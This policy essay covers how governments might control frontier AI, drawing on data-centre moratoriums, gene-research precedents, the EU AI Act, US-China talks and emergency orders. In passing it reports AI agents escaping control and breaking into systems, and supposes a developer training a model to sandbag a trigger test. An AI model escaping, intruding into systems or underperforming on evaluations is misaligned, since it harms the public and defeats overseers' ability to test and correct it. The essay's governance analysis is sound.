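A county that wanted to halt data centres to prevent extinction would be wise to say little about that aim and cite noise and water, which are safer grounds in court. A moratorium has to give officials time to solve a problem through local rules, and a judge might reasonably doubt that a planning department could learn enough about superintelligence in six months to do so. Local halts may therefore help people who fear AI, but the rules that follow will address noise and water.

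A halt could still reduce the risk, even if that is not its purpose. Urwin argues that restrictions on data centres could delay more advanced AI. If a shortage of sites did delay the most powerful models, governments might have more time to prepare. A halt also would not require anyone to decide which models are dangerous, and developers could not evade it by hiding their research.

The effect looks small at present. The longest pauses Rystad considers would leave the country with 4 per cent less capacity at the end of 2029. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, as Epoch AI estimates, developers would make up for a 4 per cent loss of computing power in about eight days, or in three weeks if efficiency only doubled each year. A company short of capacity could also protect its training runs by limiting how much its customers use.

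The argument is also weaker if chips are scarcer than buildings. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) suggests that the main shortage could move from buildings to chips. If so, a chip that cannot go into a data centre in Ohio will go into one somewhere else, and the total amount of computing will stay the same. Local halts would then reduce that total only if they spread so widely that buildings became scarcer than chips.

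A national halt on building data centres would largely avoid these problems. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed halting construction of AI data centres above 20 megawatts until Congress passes a comprehensive AI law that ensures public safety. Their bill ties construction directly to AI safety, and developers could not avoid it by moving to another state. However, it would leave existing data centres running, and it has attracted little support in Congress.

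Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) argues that moratoriums will not slow the national momentum behind data centres and are useful only if governments spend the time gathering data, making companies more open and involving residents. It mainly discusses the facilities' effects on their neighbours, but the argument is even stronger for existential risk. Towns usually learn little about what will run inside the data centres they approve, and they learn nothing about the models a developer is training elsewhere by blocking its data centre.

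Towns could bargain with data-centre developers for reports on customers and training runs, which Congress has not yet required. St. Louis negotiated about $15 million in community benefits for one data-centre project, along with targets on hiring and transparency, and a similar agreement could include these reports. Pennsylvania now requires local consent before it issues state permits, so towns there are in a good position to ask. A developer that has spent a year looking for a site would probably accept a reporting duty to keep it, but some agency would need staff who could use the reports.

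## Other countries and agreements between them

Towns, states and Congress have little power over developers abroad. Governments faced a similar problem with recombinant DNA in the 1970s, because a well-equipped biology laboratory in any country could make it. Within a few years most countries doing the research had similar safety rules, although no treaty required them.

### How gene-research rules spread

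Britain began studying the risks of genetic manipulation in July 1974, the month of the biologists' letter, when the botanist Eric Ashby took charge of a working party. A second group, under Robert Williams, published a code of practice in August 1976. The Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group (GMAG) then started reviewing experiments one at a time. Its members included scientists, trade unionists, employers and representatives of the public.

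From August 1978, anyone in Britain who planned genetic manipulation work, including companies, had to notify the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group (GMAG) and the workplace-safety inspectorate. The US Congress failed that year to extend American rules to companies. British ministers could impose the requirement by regulation because a 1974 law on health and safety at work already gave them the power.

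GMAG also found a better way to estimate risk than the NIH, which set its precautions largely by the species the DNA came from. The biologist Sydney Brenner proposed multiplying three estimates: the chance that the organism would get into a person and survive, the chance that the foreign gene would work there, and the chance that its product would do harm. If these were one in a million, one in a thousand and one in a thousand (invented figures), the overall risk would be one in a trillion. Each estimate was partly a guess, but people who disagreed about an experiment could at least see which estimate they disagreed about.

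The European Science Foundation, an association of research funders, recommended the British code in 1976, and national committees in other European countries mostly adopted British or American containment levels or a mixture of the two. The European Commission proposed a binding law in 1978 but dropped it as fears subsided. In 1982 member states agreed only to a recommendation that laboratories register their work, and the first binding European rules were not adopted until 1990.

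Countries had good reasons to copy the American and British rules. Few had enough experts to write their own from nothing, and the existing texts were free. Biologists exchanged strains and trained in one another's laboratories, so they wanted compatible standards. The NIH required its grantees abroad to follow its Guidelines or comparable national ones. The precautions were also fairly cheap, and a government that adopted them could tell worried citizens it was doing what the Americans did.

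Governments also copied each other when they relaxed the rules, because none wanted its scientists to work under tighter limits than their rivals. West Germany shows how a country with different rules could fall behind. In 1984 the chemical company Hoechst sought permission to make human insulin with engineered bacteria in Frankfurt. A court ruled in 1989 that no law allowed such a plant, and production began only in 1998, 16 years after the American company Eli Lilly started selling the same kind of insulin.

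The NIH and GMAG could safely let competition loosen their rules because the organisms were harmless. If governments copied one another's AI rules in the same way, the least cautious large country might set the standard for a technology that was still dangerous.

### Bans on inheritable gene editing

Gene editing is heritable when it changes an embryo, egg or sperm in a way that the resulting child can pass on. The technique CRISPR made such changes cheap after 2012. In a 2020 survey, Françoise Baylis and colleagues found relevant policies in 96 countries. Seventy-five of these prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five with exceptions, and no country expressly permitted it. Countries' methods of control vary widely.

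| Place | Rule | Consequence of breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | A licensing authority can approve research on edited embryos for up to 14 days, but not a pregnancy | Up to 10 years in prison |
| United States | Congress bars the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering an application | A trial without the FDA's permission is illegal |
| China in 2018 | Official guidelines prohibited it | No specific criminal penalty |
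| China since March 2021 | The criminal code prohibits it | Up to seven years in prison |

About 30 European countries have also joined a 1997 convention that forbids it. Britain has not joined, but its rules are among the strictest in practice. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority licenses both fertility clinics and embryo research, so it knows who is able to do the work. In 2016 it allowed Kathy Niakan of the Francis Crick Institute in London to edit embryos but not implant them. In 2015 Parliament had made a narrow exception for one related treatment while keeping its other controls. The treatment replaces faulty DNA in the mitochondria, which supply a cell's energy. The authority approves each patient separately, and in 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported the first eight births.

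The American rule is a clause that Congress has attached to the FDA's budget since December 2015. The FDA may not acknowledge an application for a trial that would create or modify an embryo with an inheritable change, so the law treats the application as if it had never arrived. This blocks legal trials very effectively, but it also keeps the FDA from learning who wants to run one and how they would do it. The clause also lapses if Congress does not renew it.

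### When one person breaks the rule

In November 2018, He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced that a woman had given birth to twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable the gene CCR5, which encodes a protein that HIV commonly uses to enter cells. At least one twin still had a working copy, so she probably gained no protection from HIV. He had forged an ethics approval. A second woman later gave birth to a third edited child.

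Several American scientists knew about He Jiankui's plans to create gene-edited babies. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of He's companies, learned of the pregnancy about six months before the birth and objected in a private email. Regulators had no one assigned to receive such a warning.

On 30 December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. It also convicted two colleagues. China then added the specific offence to its criminal code. These penalties may have deterred others, since no scientist credibly claimed to have repeated the experiment in the following years.

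Some investors still want to pursue embryo editing. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Preventive, a San Francisco company backed by Sam Altman of OpenAI, had looked for places that would allow it, including the United Arab Emirates, whose ban was one of five with exceptions in Baylis's survey. Preventive's founder said the company would not try to produce a baby before research showed that the method was safe. In South Africa, research-ethics guidelines issued in 2024 describe conditions for inheritable editing, although lawyers dispute whether an older law forbids it. A company needs permission from only one country, and bans elsewhere may make that permission more valuable.

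A ban on inheritable gene editing can still work if it is occasionally violated. He Jiankui's experiment seriously wronged three children by putting them at risk, but it did not endanger everyone else, and the ban still protected the children whom other scientists might have edited. A rule against building an uncontrollable AI system, however, might fail completely the first time someone broke it.

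In another respect, AI is easier to control than human gene editing. Few organisations have enough chips to train a frontier model, whereas He Jiankui needed only a small team, a fertility clinic and a few willing couples to create gene-edited babies.

### What the European Commission may do about AI models

The European Union's AI Act is binding in all 27 member states and applies to foreign companies that offer their models there. It covers "general-purpose" models, which can perform many tasks. Developers of the most advanced ones must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks. These include loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold.

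Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office. It may:

- request documents and information from a developer;
- evaluate a model, for which the developer must give it access;
- request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model;
- fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

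The €15 million figure sets the maximum fine only for companies with turnover below €500 million. For a company with annual turnover equal to Anthropic's July rate, the maximum would be nearly $2 billion, or 11 days of revenue. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

The European Commission's *Article 101* lists grounds for fining a company, including breaking the Act's rules, giving misleading information, refusing access to a model and ignoring a requested measure, such as withdrawing a model. The Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can also make a company's own promises binding. This would have been useful with Anthropic's old pledge to pause, which the company was free to drop.

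No US federal agency has powers over frontier models comparable to the European Commission's. But the Commission's strongest measure applies only to the European market, so a developer could withdraw its model from Europe and continue training a more dangerous one in the United States.

### What the Commission has done so far

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, whose firm represents developers, gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. The Mondaq article describes two sets of requests. One asked developers of advanced models about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries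 of their training data, and mainly concerned copyright.

After the summer's break-ins, OpenAI and Anthropic received requests about how they contain and test their models. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, which the AI Office found insufficient. On 9 October the Commission also called a special meeting of its scientific panel of 60 independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, to discuss loss of control and AI systems that improve themselves.

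On 6 November, the AI Office sent the two companies further questions, asking how many incidents had occurred, which models had caused them and which had taken place in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters in Lisbon that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. Virkkunen still spoke of opening investigations as a possible next step, although Euronews called the October requests an investigation.

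Lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said the rules do not apply during testing but start to apply if the model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. A court may accept this reading, but it would give the Commission authority over an escape only after it had happened.

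The AI Office may also have too few staff. Before enforcement began, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. They have to judge the work of companies that can pay far more for the same expertise.

European rules could still spread as the gene-research rules did. A developer that has prepared a risk assessment and hired outside testers for Europe can show the same work to regulators elsewhere at little extra cost, and a smaller country can copy the European text. China is unlikely to need that text. Lee and Hedlin write in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that China's internet regulator recently began requiring safety tests and protection against loss of control. However, several Chinese agencies share supervision.

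### The talks between the United States and China

On 25 September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced a dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. The Chinese government confirmed both the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Both announcements said the next exchange would be by the end of November.

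US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech reported on 11 November that the US or China could use the planned channel to warn the other promptly about a serious incident. He also expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet.

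President Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". This goes further than a 2024 statement by President Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new agreement would not cover a civilian company that lost control of a model during training.

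At a summit in Shenzhen, Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control. Trump said there that AI needed careful handling but that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. The two governments had not yet settled the details of the incident channel. The presidents expected to meet again in Miami in December.

The channel most resembles a 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other at once about any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. Each government could expect to hear about an accident because its own armed forces held the weapons, whereas private companies hold the most advanced AI models. Lee and Hedlin point out that neither US federal law nor the White House Accord specifically requires these companies to report safety incidents to the government. The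 main federal testing centre has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with nearly $90 million for Britain's AI Security Institute. A US official using the channel to Beijing might therefore know only what a company had chosen to disclose.

California could supply part of what is missing, since OpenAI has reported about 80 losses of control to the state. A federal reporting law would be more dependable, because California receives these reports under a law written for the state's own purposes.

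### Why AI tempts states more than gene editing does

A government that allowed inheritable gene editing would gain little, because any advantage to the children would be small and uncertain and would take decades to appear. Recombinant DNA seemed likely to create new industries, but most governments could pursue those under the common safety rules.

The Soviet Union was less open than the Asilomar scientists where it saw a military advantage. It joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans germ weapons but does not provide for inspections, and then built a large secret programme that used genetic engineering to make germs more dangerous. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had continued. Other governments took years to learn how large it was.

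Officials in Washington and Beijing expect AI to bring wealth and military power, perhaps soon. A government that slowed its developers would worry that its rival was secretly going faster. In his interview after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent also said the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China, which gives Beijing another reason for distrust.

### How fear of losing control could support an agreement

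Loss of control over AI differs from most military dangers because neither the American nor the Chinese government would win. If either country's system escaped and could not be stopped, both countries would suffer. Each government therefore has a selfish reason to want the other's developers to be careful.

A rough calculation with invented values shows when that reason would be strong enough. Suppose a country values gaining a lead at 1, falling behind at −1, and a loss of control anywhere at −20. If both countries have agreed to hold back, one that cheats gains 1 but creates some chance of losing control. It does better by cheating only if that chance is below 5 per cent. At 10 per cent the expected loss is 2, which outweighs the gain, while at 2 per cent it is 0.4. The 5 per cent threshold is also the median expert's estimate of the danger from superintelligence in the 2023 survey.

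Now suppose the other country is already racing, with a 10 per cent chance of disaster. If joining raises that chance to 12 per cent, it adds 0.4 to the expected loss but avoids the harm of falling behind, so a selfish government would join. The same fear can therefore lead to restraint or to a race, depending on what each government believes the other is doing.

Verification would matter more to an agreement than goodwill. Checking where chips are and who buys them could provide some of that verification. Relatively few countries would have to take part at first. American machines had about 75 per cent of the computing power of the AI supercomputers that Epoch AI had identified by early 2025, and Chinese machines had about 15 per cent. Checking what a company does inside a data centre would be harder, because neither government would want foreign inspectors to see its country's best models.

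The calculation also depends on what leaders believe. A president who agreed with Yann LeCun would put the chance of disaster near zero and see no reason to hold back. Leaders may care more about their own position than their country's expected losses, and one who feared defeat soon might accept a large risk. Exchanging test results could change some minds, particularly if Chinese and American researchers each found the same dangerous behaviour in their own models.

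An agreement to report escapes by AI systems would be easier to keep than an agreement to slow down AI development. Neither side would fall behind by complying, and cheating would sometimes be visible, because a government whose computers were attacked by a foreign AI system would know that nobody had warned it. Other countries would also have a reason to join, since OpenAI's agents have already broken into an Australian government website.

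## How long political responses take and how fast AI changes

Governments could take months to negotiate an agreement on reporting AI escapes, and legislatures usually need longer to pass a law. Developers keep releasing more capable models in the meantime, so a rule may already be out of date when it takes effect.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in 1980 that people can easily change the course of a new technology but do not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they understand the harms, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

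Waiting can still be the right choice. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson points out that countries put millions of polluting cars on the road and cleaned them up later. He counts this as a success only if nature does not collapse suddenly or irreversibly in the meantime.

A calculation with invented figures shows why it matters whether harm can be repaired. Suppose a technology has a 10 per cent chance of being harmful, and controlling it would cost 10 now or 40 once people depend on it. If the harm in the meantime were repairable and cost 20, waiting would cost 60 in the bad case, or 6 on average, which is less than 10. If the harm were permanent and cost 1,000, waiting would cost at least 100 on average.

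A rule may become less useful even as the evidence for it grows. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) makes this point about systems in which harm spreads quickly, such as a faulty trading program that many investors use.

Collingridge advised people to keep their options open and prefer decisions they could later correct. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers but cannot recall weights it has published. By Collingridge's reasoning, governments should decide early whether to let developers publish a dangerous model's weights.

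Parson thinks recombinant DNA was easier to control than most new technologies, despite the uncertainty about its risks, because governments funded much of the research and the scientists knew one another. He groups AI with loosely defined technologies whose risks are hard to understand and control. He wrote before anyone had built a frontier model, and these models need thousands of chips, which has made control easier than he expected.

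### How long the rules took

*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) uses the term "pacing problem" for the inability of legal institutions to keep up with technology. The table shows the delay for four sets of rules, counted from the first public proposal, except in Illinois, where it is counted from the signing of the law. The last two columns estimate how much AI's time horizon would grow over the same number of months.

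| Rules | Start of count | Duty binds | Months | Growth if the horizon doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH Guidelines | July 1974 | June 1976 | 23 | 54 times | 10 times |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | July 2026 | January 2028 | 18 | 23 times | 6 times |
| RAISE Act (New York) | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 | 45 times | 9 times |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2025 | 51 | 6,900 times | 160 times |

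The NIH took 23 months to issue guidelines for recombinant DNA research. The delay did little harm because biologists paused the riskiest experiments for the first seven months and had interim rules for the rest. AI developers have made no comparable promise to limit their work while legislatures write rules.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them during the negotiations, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until a year after they took effect.

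Some of the delay is useful. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act about a year before its main requirements take effect, which gives companies time to write safety plans. Illinois needs qualified auditors before it can require audits, and an audit by someone who does not understand frontier models could give false reassurance.

### How much AI changes in that time

An AI model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, often 50 per cent, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*m*/*d*) in *m* months. At the four-month rate, it would double 4.5 times in the 18 months before the Illinois audits, growing about 23-fold. The testing organisation METR found an average doubling time of roughly seven months for 2019 to 2025. This is the more realistic rate for the EU, since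 horizons grew more slowly in the early 2020s.

METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles every 3.6 months. By the time the Illinois audits start, about 14 months after the update, that length would have grown from one week to about 15 weeks at the new rate of doubling, 11 weeks if it doubled every four months, or 4 weeks if it doubled every seven.

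These projections are uncertain. In May, METR said its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then. It has since added much longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues still warn that capabilities are "getting harder to measure" (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

Models also do better when a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that real work is messier than METR's tasks. He finds that from June to October, the length of task OpenAI's models could complete inside the company at 80 per cent success grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

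The calculation shows that the models in use when a law takes effect may be very different from the ones lawmakers knew when they wrote it. But a 23-fold longer horizon doesn't mean 23 times the danger. A model that can program for months may be no more likely to escape than one that can program for a week, or the danger may rise suddenly somewhere between the two.

Progress may also be speeding up. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's range was 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate and that METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI's help with research. At twice the earlier rate, models would improve as much during an 18-month legal delay as they previously did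 in 36 months. Across METR's range, the equivalent is 23 to 54 months.

### Duties that start when a capability appears

A legislature could pass a law now that imposes a duty only when a test finds a particular capability. Congress could, for example, require continuous outside inspection of any developer whose AI systems had doubled the pace of its research. This would remove the wait between discovering a danger and passing a law about it. *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026), a review of Matthijs Maas's book on AI governance, reports that Maas favours focusing on capabilities.

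Congress used a similar trigger for banks in 1991, after regulators had let failing banks stay open too long. When a bank's capital falls to 2 per cent of its assets, regulators normally have 90 days to take it over. The trigger made it harder for them to keep a failing bank open in the hope that it would recover.

But a trigger depends on honest measurement. In 2008 a federal regulator let the mortgage lender IndyMac count $18 million it received in May as if it had arrived by the end of March. This kept IndyMac officially "well capitalized" for the first quarter, but it failed in July.

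An AI developer could likewise train a model to do badly on the test that triggers a duty. Even honest measurements could be too imprecise to show whether the duty applies. If an inspection duty started when AI doubled the pace of research, Anthropic could cite the bottom of METR's range to argue that it hadn't started, and a regulator could cite the top to argue that it had. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks Anthropic appears to have already crossed its own safety policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

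The organisation that runs the test would also gain a great deal of power, because an unelected private group could impose costly duties on a company by publishing a number. The public could not easily check the METR report on Anthropic, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, saying that this evidence could help competitors. A court or public agency would need to see the full evidence and hear appeals. Legislators could also make the duty apply unless the developer showed that its model lacked the capability, so it would gain nothing from an unclear result.

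### Letting an agency change the threshold

American drug law shows what an agency can do with the power to update a rule. In the early 1980s chemists made legal versions of banned drugs by slightly altering their molecules. The government typically needed six to twelve months to ban each new version. In 1984 Congress let the attorney general ban a drug temporarily after 30 days' notice when necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety. The ban lapsed after at most 18 months unless the government had completed the slower process.

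This was faster, but chemists could still alter a molecule faster than officials could ban it. In 2018 the government temporarily banned a whole class of substances related to fentanyl, because banning them one by one had not worked. As algorithms improve, an AI agency that could only adjust a computing threshold might have the same trouble. It would do better with the power to cover any model that had a dangerous capability.

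Existing and proposed AI laws differ in how their thresholds can be changed. The European Commission can raise or lower its 10^25 threshold unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object, normally within three months. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would allow only increases.

Parson supports giving technical bodies more authority, including some say over what the rules cover. He acknowledges that this would move power from elected institutions towards experts. Defendants made a related objection to the temporary drug bans, arguing that Congress had let the country's chief prosecutor write criminal law. In 1991 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the power to issue these bans, partly because Congress had set clear limits on it.

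Similar limits would suit AI. An agency could lower a threshold quickly, but the change would lapse after a year unless the legislature approved it. If the agency were wrong, some companies would do a year of unnecessary paperwork, which is much less harmful than leaving a dangerous model outside the law.

### Emergency orders

The US government has already forced a company to withdraw frontier models. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours.

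Amazon researchers had reported a way past the safeguards on Fable, the version meant for the public, which could expose security flaws in software. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the department probably relied on export law, which lets it send a company a letter imposing a licence requirement immediately. The department had used such letters to block chip sales to China. President Trump had recently set up a voluntary review of advanced models that gave the government no power to block a release (*Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, Tech Times, 2026).

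Anthropic said that hundreds of millions of people had access to the model. Collingridge would have expected a technology that widely available to be slow to control, but the company ran the models on its own servers and could switch them off.

The decision was badly made. Agencies in the same department had tested Fable and approved its launch days earlier. The order did not cover OpenAI, whose models had shown comparable abilities. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, later told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). The order could also have kept some of Anthropic's foreign researchers from fixing the fault.

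The legal basis was also "novel and uncertain", according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, because a user who sends a question to a model never receives the model itself. The public first saw the letter when Bloomberg published it four days later. A lawsuit followed on 23 June, but the government lifted the restrictions a week later, as Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*.

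Rozenshtein calls the letter "standardless". Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the government, so its suspicion of political punishment was understandable. The company said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair process set out in law, and it did not object to emergency powers as such.

The FRONTIER Act's stricter standard for emergency orders would make an order like the June restrictions harder to justify. But the hearing it offers might come too late, since the Secretary could take 30 days to decide a company's challenge and the June restrictions lasted only 18. Publishing the reasons for an order within a day or two, with secret details removed, would give courts and rival companies an early chance to spot favouritism.

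The order also concerned only hacking by people who used the models, and it did not stop Anthropic from training new ones. It may still have encouraged other companies to cooperate. Mondaq's *License To Model* describes the government's voluntary reviews as backed by the threat of immediate export controls.

### How quickly institutions act after a shock

Other institutions have acted within days of a disaster, though sometimes only when it was the second of its kind. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. That December, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that without a fix, the 737 MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on one. A second crash killed 157 people in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019. China grounded the 737 MAX the next day, and the FAA grounded it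 on 13 March.

Congress can also move fast. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008, Congress passed a $700 billion rescue of the financial system within 18 days, even though the House rejected the first version. If AI's time horizon doubled every four months, it would grow by only about 11 per cent in that time. A law passed that quickly would not be badly out of date, but an escaped model might do a great deal of damage in 18 days.

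More than four months after the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, Congress had still passed no law on frontier models. The break-in killed nobody, and members of Congress disagreed about what a law should contain.

Treasury officials had outlined a bank rescue in April 2008, five months before Lehman failed, so they did not have to start from scratch. Congress could prepare for an AI emergency by settling who may stop a model, what evidence they need and which court reviews the order. It would then have a bill ready to pass after an accident, when a veto or a filibuster would be harder to defend.
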